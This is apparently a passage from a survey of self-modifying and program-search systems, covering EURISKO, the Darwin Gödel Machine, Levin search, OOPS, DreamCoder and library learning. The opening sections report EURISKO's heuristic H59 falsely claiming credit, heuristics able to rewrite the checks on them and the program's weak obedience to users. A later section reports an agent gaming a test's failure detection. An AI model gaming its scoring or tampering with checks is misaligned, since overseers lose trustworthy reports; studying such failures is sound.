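### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

One of the first heuristics EURISKO made, called H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and colleagues were excited but could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it closely, they eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a conjecture with a high Worth. Johnson describes the same behavior and adds that the heuristic did nothing else useful.

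H59 exploited the program's *credit assignment*, its way of deciding which component deserves credit or blame for a result. EURISKO raised a heuristic's Worth when its discoveries turned out well, so it had to record which heuristic had discovered what. In the 20 March log, this record is just a list attached to each task, naming the heuristics that deserve credit for it. H1's own code writes "H1" into the list for any task it adds. A heuristic could therefore get credit by writing its name in the list, and H59 did this for work it had not done.

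The usual fix, a check that rejects false claims of credit, could fail because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any check Lenat added. A heuristic could change or remove the check, and if that raised the heuristic's Worth, the change would count as an improvement. Lenat found this kind of cheating especially hard to prevent. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

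Lenat does not say what the protected code contained or how well it worked. This protection can stop a heuristic from tampering with the scoring, but it does not make the score a good measure of usefulness. EURISKO could not change the rules of Traveller either, but it still found loopholes in them.

### Other failures of control

During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced another heuristic, which was to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it early, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had deleted it last, the program would have lost every heuristic it had made.

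Lenat's group had foreseen something like this. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a draft about the project, describes a heuristic that destroys any unit requiring too much record-keeping, and notes that the heuristic might one day apply to itself.

Other failures were more ordinary. Some new heuristics kept triggering themselves in an endless loop. EURISKO also discovered the concept of an *atom*, a basic data object in Lisp, and then damaged its working environment by overwriting parts of atoms. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs. Storing the loop this way still helped EURISKO explain more clearly what it was doing and detect many endless loops by comparing running times with past averages.

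Users had limited authority over EURISKO while it ran. If someone asked to define or change a concept, the program put the request on its agenda with a very high priority, but another task could still come first. It responded quickly to interruptions because it had rules about being courteous, but nothing built into the system required it to.

Lenat intended this because he wanted EURISKO to act more like a fellow researcher than a pupil as it developed, and he thought AI researchers would enjoy seeing a program keep control. It behaved more obediently for mathematicians. But this design meant that the program's responsiveness depended on rules of the kind it could rewrite. People could still stop it from outside. The 20 March log includes an interruption during which someone opened two heuristics in an editor.

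### What critics doubted and what people can now check

Outsiders had to rely on Lenat's papers to understand these programs. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive results. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in *AM*, they also criticized a wider habit in AI research, where a written theory may differ from the program that supposedly supports it and the writer may play down the difference.

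Lenat (1982) conceded a good deal in a draft reply to the critics, strongly agreeing with their general point and wishing only that they had chosen someone else's program. The published list of AM's heuristics had 243 entries, but the program had only about 150 separate rules, some of them very large, because Lenat had combined several heuristics into single blocks of code. Lenat defended the description of AM's control structure as accurate. Lenat also wrote that much of AM's power came from building and testing tiny Lisp programs, an aspect the critics had found obscure.

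In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown developed this last point into a new explanation of AM's success. Many mathematical concepts are short when written in Lisp, so small changes to one concept often produce another. By this account, AM depended heavily on a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics. EURISKO's slots were an attempt to create the same kind of match for heuristics.

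In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) partly rebuilt both programs and found a more specific reason for AM's failure. AM had reached numbers through an operation called CANONIZE, which turned lists of the same length into identical lists of a single repeated symbol. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". But CANONIZE could detect only a few simple patterns in the structure of lists, and its output had no such structure left, so it could not build anything further from numbers, and AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program needs to produce concepts that its own methods can reuse.

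Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations that Lenat had given over the years. Lenat first credited the heuristics, then the match with Lisp, and finally said that both programs had lacked a huge stock of everyday knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts would have led to interesting mathematics under almost any guidance. A program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, provided some evidence for this. It applied a set of such operations by brute force and rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

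For decades nobody could settle these questions by looking at EURISKO's code, because Lenat had kept it private and later said that no copy remained. In late 2023, after Lenat's death, the programmer White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files for both programs had turned up in a public archive of old Stanford computer files. The search had started from file names in Lenat's thesis. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs on a revived form of the original Lisp system.

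People can now compare Lenat's descriptions with the code and the logs. For example, the 1983 paper refers to "dozens" of slots, and a log that Lenat (1981) saved on 24 March records 57. Heuristics called HAvoid, HAvoid2 and HAvoid2AND appear in the 29 March log, and they sound like the rules EURISKO wrote after H12′ failed. The files should show what these heuristics do and may show whether EURISKO or Lenat wrote them.

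Researchers could also run EURISKO without anyone removing its bad heuristics each morning, which would be a fairer test of how well it can manage itself. They could not exactly reproduce the runs that led to the Traveller wins, because EURISKO made some choices at random and Lenat's daily decisions were not part of the program.

### Agents that edit their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea of a program that rewrites itself, this time using language models. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system tests its changes instead.

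The system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one to modify, favouring agents that score well and have not yet produced many new versions. A language model reads the records of a task the agent did badly on and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to implement the suggestion, leaving its language model unchanged. If the new version still works, it joins the archive.

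After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files. These agents could edit ordinary code without dividing it into small slots as Lenat did, probably because a language model can read long code and make a sensible change, while EURISKO's editing operations mostly swapped one term for another.

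The agents could not edit the archive or the method for choosing from it, which gave the system something like EURISKO's protected meta-level. Even so, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that one agent improved its score by interfering with how a test detected failures. *Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to EURISKO because it also lets agents edit the procedure that proposes and makes the changes.

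## How can a search through all programs reuse what it has already found?

EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine edit programs they already have, so their results depend on where they start and which edits they try. Another approach is to search through every program a given language allows. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to do this that is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be, but it is far too slow for most problems. Ray Solomonoff and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to make it practical by having the search build on its earlier solutions.

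### Levin's universal search

Levin's method needs a test that recognises a correct answer. It also needs a *prior probability* for every program, which reflects how promising the program is before the search begins. A common rule gives a program of *l* bits the probability 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the probability.

The search sets a total time *T* and runs each program for at most *T* multiplied by its probability. If no program passes the test, the search doubles *T* and starts again. When *T* is 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program can run for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for only one. The search stops each program when its share of the time runs out, so a program that would run forever can't block the others.

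Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, explained the reasoning with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize. A gambler who hopes to spend as little as possible before winning should start with the bet with the best chance per dollar. A search uses time instead of money, so it should start with the candidates with the highest probability per second of testing. Levin's search roughly follows this order, even though nobody knows the running times in advance.

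Suppose the right program has probability *p* and takes time *t* to run and check. The search reaches it once *T* is at least *t*/*p*. The repeated doubling adds only a small factor to the total time, which Solomonoff puts at less than 2*t*/*p*. For a program of *l* bits, *t*/*p* equals 2^*l* × *t*, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives Levin's bound in this form.

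The factor 2^*l* depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. If some unknown program sorts lists faster than any other, Levin's search takes a fixed multiple of that program's time, however long the list is. The method is optimal in this sense. The blog Computational Complexity (2024) summarises Levin's theorem as optimal time up to a constant factor, plus a term comparable to the length of the input.

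The constant makes hard problems impractical, since a program 20 bits longer multiplies it by about a million. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits set by physics, might take one minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. A 300-bit program of the same kind would be out of reach for centuries. In 2002, Marcus Hutter found a method that cuts the constant factor to about 5, but it adds a fixed amount of computation that may be just as enormous.

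### Solomonoff's plan for learning from each solution

Levin's search learns nothing from the problems it solves. Solomonoff made the same complaint about GPS in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, pointing out that it would take just as long to solve the same problem again the next day. In his January 1979 notes, *LevinSearch79*, he had already sketched a "Thinking Machine" that works through an ordered series of problems.

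In the 1986 version of the plan, the machine solves a problem with Levin's search and then spends about as long updating its probabilities. To do this, it looks for a shorter description of everything it has solved so far. It gives short codes, and therefore high probabilities, to sequences of operations that keep recurring. The machine then moves on to a slightly harder problem.

The update can greatly shorten the search. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10^−16. The search would need more than 300 years to find it. If the update halves the length of the solution's code, the probability rises to 10^−8 and the search takes 100 seconds.

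A teacher who knows a solution can calculate *t*/*p* for it before setting the problem. Solomonoff called this number the *conceptual jump size* and used it to check that the machine could solve the next problem. He expected the calculation to become impossible as the machine improved, because the teacher would no longer understand the machine well enough. The teacher would then have to treat it like a human student and look at which problems it solved easily to infer what it had learned.

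Solomonoff left the details of the update largely open. Updating requires picking out useful pieces of old solutions and learning when each one applies. He thought this was easy to specify in theory but hard to do quickly. A person would make the updates until the machine had learned enough to make its own.

Solomonoff also had no complete series of problems to train the machine on, and had worked mainly on elementary algebra. One way to write a series is to take a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into simpler functions, set a problem for each function, and present the problems in reverse order. In an abstract for the workshop *Universal Learning Algorithms and Optimal Search* (NIPS, 2002), he called the training series perhaps the most critical part of the system. Another abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, calls the update the harder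 task, since faster computers can manage bigger jumps between problems.

In 1986 Solomonoff admitted that "very little has been programmed". The only program written specifically for the system compressed text. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a small working version that writes programs in the language Scheme. After solving a problem, it adjusts the probabilities of the grammar rules it used and adds the solution to its library. It learned to square a number in 25,806 trials, then learned to compute fourth powers in 25,056 trials by applying the squaring function twice. The library helped with problems close to the ones already solved, but the program did not learn the factorial function, a common beginner's exercise that multiplies all the whole numbers up to a given one. Özkural stopped that run after more than a day on the fifth example.

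### How OOPS stores and reuses programs

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tried a simpler kind of update in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). When the search solved a problem, they raised the probability of the successful program and lowered the probabilities of the others. Schmidhuber later objected that the size of the change was arbitrary, and that a change suited to one problem could slow the search on the next. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) instead stores each successful program where later programs can use it.

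A program in OOPS is a string of instructions called *tokens*. OOPS starts running a program before all of it has been written. When execution reaches the end of the string and the program has not finished, OOPS tries each possible next token in turn. The part written so far is a *prefix* of the longer programs it could become. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

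OOPS handles each new task, say task *n*, as follows:

1. Set a time limit *T*.
2. Spend up to half of *T* on programs that begin with the most recent successful program. Test them only on task *n*.
3. Spend up to half of *T* on programs that start afresh. Test them on all the tasks from 1 to *n*.
4. If neither search succeeds, double *T* and repeat both.
5. *Freeze* the first program that succeeds, which means making its storage permanently unwritable, and go on to the next task.

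The extended programs do not need to be run on the old tasks again, because the frozen program solved those tasks without requesting any more tokens. It will therefore always finish them before it reaches the new part.

Any new program can use the frozen ones through ordinary instructions. It can call a frozen program by its number, or copy frozen code into working memory, edit the copy and run the result.

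A prefix can also change the probabilities of the tokens that may follow it, which redirects the search for the rest of that program. Schmidhuber calls this *metasearching*. OOPS undoes the changes when it goes back to try a different token. They also cannot slow the rest of the search, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so a prefix can only redistribute the time already allotted to it. A bad search rule therefore wastes only that prefix's share of the time, whereas a bad heuristic in EURISKO could damage the whole program.

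### What a call to stored code can save

Suppose the shortest program that solves a new task from scratch is 40 bits long. If a frozen program already solves most of the task, a new program that calls it might need only 15 bits. The factor in Levin's bound falls from 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, to 2^15, which is 32,768. If the solution takes 1,000 steps to run on a computer that performs a million steps a second, the search time falls from about 35 years to 33 seconds.

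The speed-up is smaller if the stored code is slow, because the bound also includes running time. If the version that calls stored code took a million times as many steps as the one written from scratch, the speed-up would fall from a factor of about 33 million to about 33.

Storing a useless program in OOPS does less harm than storing a useless macro, which adds a choice at every step of a search. A stored program adds no new token. Before OOPS has stored a fifth program, any program that calls number five fails. Once the fifth program is stored, the same call works, and no other program becomes less probable.

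But the call has to specify which stored program to run. If 5 of the 15 bits select one of 32 stored programs, selecting one of about a million would take 20 bits. The new program would then be 30 bits long, and the search would take about 12 days instead of 33 seconds. Schmidhuber expected useful code to become harder to find and edit as frozen programs accumulated, so he expected much of what OOPS learned to be about how to use its older programs. Mitchell's robot and MACLEARN also left this indexing problem unsolved.

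### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber calls a search *bias-optimal* if it finds any solution with probability *p* and running time *t* within a total time of *t*/*p*. OOPS can take up to eight times as long. Dividing its time between extensions and fresh programs, doubling the time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs each account for a factor of 2. Schmidhuber expected the total slowdown on real computers, including hardware overhead, to stay below a factor of about 100.

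This guarantee applies to the current task, given the initial probabilities and whatever code OOPS has frozen so far. It does not mean that the initial instructions are good or that the frozen code will be useful for future tasks. OOPS freezes the first program that works, even if a slightly longer search would have found one easier to reuse.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the order of the tasks. OOPS does not break a hard task into easier ones and freeze the results, so a person has to supply the easier tasks. A badly chosen series can take longer than the final task would alone. OOPS must also be able to undo everything a failed program does, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot.

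Reuse helps only if the tasks have something in common, and most possible pairs of programs do not. Schmidhuber responds that the problems people care about are far from a random sample. Teachers choose exercises with similar solutions, and an engineer's next task is often to improve slightly on the last result.

### From ones and twos to the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short program can produce all of them. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the others on top of it. It moves the *n* − 1 disks by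 the same procedure, so it has to call itself, a technique known as *recursion*.

When OOPS started directly on the puzzle, it did not find such a program within a week and never got beyond three disks. Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier series of tasks first. In task *n*, the program had to write *k* ones followed by *k* twos for every *k* up to *n*. This series also has a short recursive solution. OOPS had 73 instructions and ran on an ordinary personal computer.

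| Task | Successful program | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, *n* = 1 | two tokens | under 1 second |
| *n* = 2 to 5 | four extensions, ending with 26 tokens | under an hour or so |
| *n* = 6 | fresh program of five tokens | about 7 hours |
| *n* = 7 to 30 | same program | 20 milliseconds more |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | one token | under 1 millisecond more |
| 2 disks | fresh program of eight tokens | over 1 day |
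| 3 disks | fresh program of ten tokens | about 3 days |
| 4 to 30 disks | same program | about 4 days |

On the early tasks, OOPS kept extending its first program until it had an awkward patchwork that worked for only five cases. On the sixth task, finding a new program that solved all six was quicker than extending the old one. The new program used nothing from the five earlier solutions and turned out to work for any *n*.

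The Hanoi program benefited from earlier work, although it never calls the ones-and-twos program. Its first three tokens compute the number 2 and pass it to an instruction called *boostq*. This instruction reads through frozen program number 2, which was the general ones-and-twos program, and raises the probability of every instruction in it. Some of these instructions define a procedure and let it call itself. The remaining seven tokens use them to build the Hanoi procedure.

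Without this help, the seven essential tokens had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14. The complete ten-token program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, about 2,000 times higher. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, so it took a few days instead of several years. Here OOPS reused information about which instructions had been useful, rather than a procedure.

Schmidhuber contributed a good deal to this result. He picked a training series that taught recursion, raised the initial probabilities of several instructions, including *boostq*, and changed some of these settings between the two series. He also calculated that if he had given OOPS only the seven instructions that the Hanoi procedure uses, the procedure's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^−6. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first solving any easier tasks.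 In this experiment, a well-chosen set of instructions would have helped about 13,000 times as much as starting from the full set and learning from the first series.

AI planners of the time usually failed above 15 disks, but they searched for the moves themselves. OOPS searched for a program that generates the moves, an approach that suits this puzzle unusually well. The experiment shows that learning can transfer between two kinds of task that look unrelated, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with tasks that nobody had matched in advance.

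### What freezing protects

Frozen code stays as it was when it passed its tests, so an engineer who checks a program after task 5 will find the same instructions after task 60. OOPS protects every solution this way, while EURISKO protected only a small core of its code. New programs can edit copies of old ones, but the copies exist only in working memory.

Freezing code does not restrict what later programs do with it. The instruction for calling a frozen program treats it as having no inputs or outputs, so OOPS keeps no record of what the program needs to work properly. A later program could call it in conditions that no earlier test covered.

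A later program may also use frozen code without running it, as the Hanoi program did. An engineer who had approved the ones-and-twos program would have had no reason to expect its list of instructions to guide a search for ways to move disks. The effect was helpful, but no one could have discovered it by inspecting the ones-and-twos program alone.

A frozen program may solve its task with code that it writes while running. The ten tokens of the Hanoi program build a procedure in working memory each time they run, and that procedure moves the disks. To check the program, a person has to work out what the ten tokens will build. If the program edited a copy of older code, the person would also need to read the older code.

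Freezing also preserves obsolete and faulty programs. OOPS has no way to remove a frozen program, so the 26-token patchwork remained in storage after the five-token program had made it obsolete. A program that passed its tests by luck would remain too, and later programs could call it, copy it or use it to guide their search. An engineer who found the fault could add a corrected version, but frozen programs that called the faulty version would still call it.

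## How does a system decide which pieces of its programs to keep?

OOPS keeps every program that solves a task. STRIPS and MACLEARN discard some of their macros, but only by rules of thumb their designers picked. Solomonoff proposed a more general method, looking for the shortest description of everything the machine had solved so far, but he left open how to find one quickly. Researchers in *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs from examples or specifications, have since built systems that search for such descriptions, an approach they call *library learning*. These systems store a piece of code if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions.

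### The compression objective

The *description length* of a program is the number of symbols or bits needed to write it in a given language. Suppose a system has solved *n* tasks with the programs *ρ*₁ to *ρ*ₙ. Write DL(*L*) for the length of a library *L*, and DL(*ρ* | *L*) for the length of a program after the system has rewritten it using the functions in *L*. The system looks for the library that minimises

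DL(*L*) + DL(*ρ*₁ | *L*) + … + DL(*ρ*ₙ | *L*)

The first term makes it costly to store everything. The other terms reward functions that shorten the solutions.

Take four programs of 10 symbols each, 40 in all. If they share a fragment of 6 symbols, the system can store it once and replace it in each program with a one-symbol call, which leaves 5 symbols per program. The saving depends on how many of the programs contain the fragment:

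| Programs that contain the fragment | Library | Programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All four | 6 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 | 26 |
| Two | 6 | 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 | 36 |
| One | 6 | 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 | 41 |

In general, storing a fragment of *k* symbols that appears *n* times saves *n*(*k* − 1) − *k* symbols. Storing a fragment that appears only once makes the total one symbol longer. Often the copies differ in one place, so the stored function needs an argument, which every call has to supply. With a one-symbol argument, the total for the four programs would be 30 instead of 26.

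When program size is measured in bits, each new function also makes every symbol longer. If a language has 16 equally likely symbols, each takes 4 bits. Adding one function raises that only slightly, to about 4.09 bits, and the example still shrinks from 160 bits to about 106. Adding 240 functions would raise it to 8 bits, twice as many as before.

Compression also speeds up searches like Levin's, which favour short programs. A library that shortens the known solutions makes them more probable in the search, and does the same for programs that use those functions to solve tasks that are still unsolved.

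### How DreamCoder learns

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, built a system around this objective. A person gives it a small base language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, each specified by a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after some change. DreamCoder then repeats a cycle of three phases, loosely named after waking and sleeping:

1. **Wake.** DreamCoder tries to solve a batch of tasks by generating programs, most probable first. A neural network looks at each task's examples and supplies the probabilities. DreamCoder keeps up to five of the best programs for each task.
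2. **Abstraction.** It looks for functions that would reduce the total description length and adds them to the library until no further addition helps.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network to predict which functions will solve a given task. Some of the training tasks are ones it has already solved. It invents the others by running random programs built from its library.

The abstraction phase is difficult because programs can share an idea without sharing much text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both work through the list by recursion, but they have few useful fragments in common because each does different arithmetic inside the recursion. DreamCoder therefore considers *refactorings*, which are rewritten versions of a program that do the same thing. Each of these two programs has about 10^14 refactorings within the limit that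 DreamCoder sets, and listing them all would take centuries. DreamCoder instead builds a graph in which refactorings share their common parts. A graph with a million nodes can represent all of them and takes minutes to compute.

One of the refactorings separates the loop from the arithmetic. The loop is then identical in both programs, and DreamCoder stores it as a function that applies any given operation to every item in a list. Programmers call this function *map*.

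Like macros, new functions reduce the number of steps in a search but add choices at each step. The network narrows those choices by giving most of them a low probability.

### From filtering a list to sorting it

A longer version of *DreamCoder*, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues released in 2020, follows one example through several layers of the library. DreamCoder trained on 109 list-processing tasks and built about 20 new functions. The ones that led to sorting were, in order:

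- *filter*, which keeps the items in a list that pass a test
- *maximum*, which finds the largest number and uses *filter*
- *nth largest*, which uses *maximum*
- a program that sorts a list by taking the *n*th largest number for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

After six cycles, DreamCoder found the sorting program in less than 10 minutes. The program makes five function calls but would need 32 if written in the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for that longer version would take more than 10^72 years.

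Ellis and colleagues tried DreamCoder in eight domains: lists, text editing, drawings, towers of blocks, text patterns such as phone numbers, mathematical curves, laws of physics and basic recursive programming. Given 10 minutes for each of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3 percent, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4 percent, even though the competitors had a hand-made library for each problem.

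In six of the domains, the researchers also compared DreamCoder with versions that lacked either the network or the ability to add functions. On drawings and towers, neither version ever solved more than 60 percent of the test problems, while the full system solved nearly all. Another version stored each solution whole, much as OOPS does. The full system solved at least as many problems as the best alternative in every domain.

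Deeper libraries, those with more layers of functions, also correlated with better results (r = 0.79). This is weaker evidence that depth itself helps, because systems that train longer tend to have both deeper libraries and more solved problems.

In the physics test, DreamCoder started with general functions for lists and arithmetic, and its tasks were 60 laws and identities. It first learned operations on vectors, then a general inverse-square law that fits both gravity and electrostatic force. Its best run solved 93.3 percent of the tasks, and the average over five runs was 84.3 percent.

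For recursive programming, Ellis and colleagues removed even *map* and similar functions, leaving a minimal set of instructions from the 1959 version of Lisp. DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory exercises with a library of 11 functions. An earlier system, EC2, built a larger library of 14 functions, but they were less general and it could not solve the harder exercises. This experiment took DreamCoder about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Training in the other domains typically took a day on 20 to 100 processors.

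Unlike OOPS, DreamCoder does not need a teacher to order its tasks, but someone still has to choose tasks that belong together. Ellis and colleagues warn that easy list problems would not prepare it for hard graph problems, because the two need different functions.

### Stitch builds functions from the top down

DreamCoder's graph of refactorings takes a lot of memory, which limits it to small collections of short programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoided the graph with a tool called Stitch, which constructs the new function directly. Their example uses three programs that contain these expressions:

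- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*)
- 2 × (3 + *x* × (2 + 1))

Stitch starts with an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece. At one stage the pattern is "3 + ?", where the question mark is a *hole* that could become anything. This pattern matches four places, including the "3 + *x*" inside the second expression. Stitch can then fill the hole with a multiplication to get "3 + *a* × *b*". The new pattern matches only three places, but it is the best function for these programs because it captures more of the code at each one.

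Filling a hole in a pattern never adds matches, so Stitch can skip most of the search. The four pieces of code that match "3 + ?" contain 7, 7, 7 and 3 symbols, not counting brackets, so no function built from this pattern can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more, it can ignore every completion of the pattern.

Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase and used about a hundredth of the memory, with similar or better compression. It handled collections of a few hundred longer programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method could not process even the simplest of these collections. To build a library, Stitch finds the best function, rewrites all the programs with it, and repeats the process. Choosing the best function at each step does not guarantee the best library overall.

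### babble looks past surface differences

Stitch compares programs as they are written, so it can't detect that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add 1 to something. DreamCoder can't either, because its refactorings only move code in and out of functions and use no facts about arithmetic. *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool, babble, that lets a person supply these facts as equations. With the equation *X* + *Y* = *Y* + *X*, babble can rewrite 1 + 3 as 3 + 1 and find the shared function "*x* + 1".

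The tool first builds a graph of every version of the programs that the equations allow. It then compares pairs of expressions from the top down, keeping the parts that match and putting a variable wherever they differ. The result is the most specific pattern that fits both expressions. A more general pattern would need more arguments.

Cao and colleagues show why this matters with three programs that draw polygons. Adding a library function that draws a polygon of any size shrinks the programs from 208 nodes (roughly, symbols) to 72, counting the library. The original programs contain two instructions that scale a shape by 1, which does nothing. Deleting them shortens the programs to 196 nodes, but a method that only compares text then gets them down to just 81, because the unscaled polygons no longer match the scaled ones and the method finds a less useful function. Given the equation that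 any shape equals itself scaled by 1, babble still compresses them to 72.

On compression tasks taken from DreamCoder's runs, babble compressed better than DreamCoder in a small fraction of the time, and adding equations improved the results further. But someone has to write correct equations for each domain.

### Compressing ordinary software

These systems mostly work on small languages with very regular grammar. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method carries over to ordinary code by applying Stitch to 122 short programs in a subset of Python. The tool had to reject more than 3,000 candidates that were only parts of valid Python expressions, and it rejected about 42,000 more that were too small to be worth showing to a programmer, such as a function that adds two numbers. Six functions were left. They made the programs about 4 percent shorter, but the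 combined length of the programs and the library grew by 1.2 percent, because each function needed extra parameters and return values to work in Python. This was a particularly hard test, because the programs averaged only seven lines and had little in common.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, questioned whether shorter code is the right goal. They point to Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program, which produces code that is famously hard to understand. Their system, Librarian, scores code by how unpredictable it is to a language model, so a long but conventional line may score lower than a short, strange one. Librarian asks a language model for several ways to rewrite a group of programs around a shared library, rejects any that pass fewer tests than the original code, and keeps the one with the lowest total score.

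Librarian cut the description length by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent on collections of programming-contest solutions. The rewritten programs also passed more tests than the originals. On average, though, 38 percent of the library functions were used only once. A simple symbol count applied to each function would have ruled these out, but Librarian compares complete rewrites, so a good rewrite can include some unnecessary functions.

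### Libraries for formal proof

Mathematical proofs are a natural place to try the same idea, because mathematicians already store reusable results as *lemmas*. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check every step of a proof, so every stored lemma is true, though it may not be useful.

The 2026 paper *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* applies the compression objective almost directly. It ranks possible lemmas by their "save-value", which is how much longer a large collection of proofs would become if every use of the lemma were written out in full. The fragment shared by all four programs in the earlier example has a save-value of 14.

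*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes TacMiner, a tool that compresses methods of proof instead of results. A Rocq proof is a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Two proofs may use the same tactics in a different order, or with unrelated steps in between. TacMiner therefore graphs which steps depend on which in each proof, and looks for patterns that the graphs share. The tactics it learned shortened proofs it had not learned from by 26 percent, compared with 9 percent for an earlier method that looked for matching sequences.

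The new tactics also helped an automatic prover that uses a language model, which proved 30 of 50 theorems with them and 11 without. This probably overstates the usual benefit, because Xin and colleagues chose theorems that the prover could already partly solve and whose known proofs could use at least one of the learned tactics.

Some systems let a language model propose lemmas without measuring compression. LEGO-Prover, for example, stores lemmas that a model predicts will be useful and retrieves them for later problems. Its developers reported better results than earlier methods and credited the growing library. But *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proof attempts by one version of the system and found no lemma copied into more than one proof. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method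 with no library, and its advantage disappeared when the two methods used equal amounts.

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a cycle modelled on DreamCoder's. In the wake phase, a language model tries to prove theorems and breaks hard ones into smaller statements. In the sleep phase, the system groups similar statements and prompts the model for a general lemma covering each group. It removes duplicates, keeps only lemmas it can prove in Lean, and drops the least used ones when the library is full. The libraries stay below 100 lemmas.

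On 154 inequality problems, the number of proofs depended heavily on how DreamProver built its library:

| Version of DreamProver | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| No library | 55 |

The third version collected many narrow lemmas and did slightly worse than a system with no library. Across three areas of mathematics, the full system used an average of 58 percent of its lemmas in proofs of new theorems. It also used about half as many tokens on each test problem as the best competing system, not counting the tokens used to build the library.

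*ProofEvolve* (2026) isolates the effect of letting a library grow. The system proved 19.8 percent of its targets when it kept its library from one target to the next, and 7.3 percent when it started each target with a fresh library. The researchers designed these targets so that later ones depended on earlier lemmas, much as the STRIPS team designed its series of robot problems. On a more ordinary set of theorems, a library of 1,000 earlier proofs raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

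### What compression does not measure

The compression objective is calculated only from problems the system has already solved. In the example with four programs, the shared fragment saves 14 symbols even if no later task ever needs it. Storing a fragment that has appeared only once increases the total number of symbols, so the system rejects it even if the next 50 tasks would all use it. Past reuse is a reasonably good guide to future reuse when new tasks resemble old ones, as they did in the tests of DreamCoder and TacMiner. It is less reliable when the kind of task changes over time. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines how people choose what to reuse in that situation.

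The basic objective also has no term for whether a person can understand the result. Compression often makes programs easier to understand anyway. DreamCoder's five-call sorting program is much easier to read than the 32-call version, as long as the reader knows what *nth largest* does. But code can repeat without having a clear purpose. One of the six functions that Leroy kept copies two values into two variables and then prints their sum. It shortens the code in three places but is hard to name well. Among DreamCoder's drawing functions, Ellis and colleagues found clear ones for polygons and spirals, but they thought two others, which they labelled "s-curve" and "arc", might be harder to interpret.

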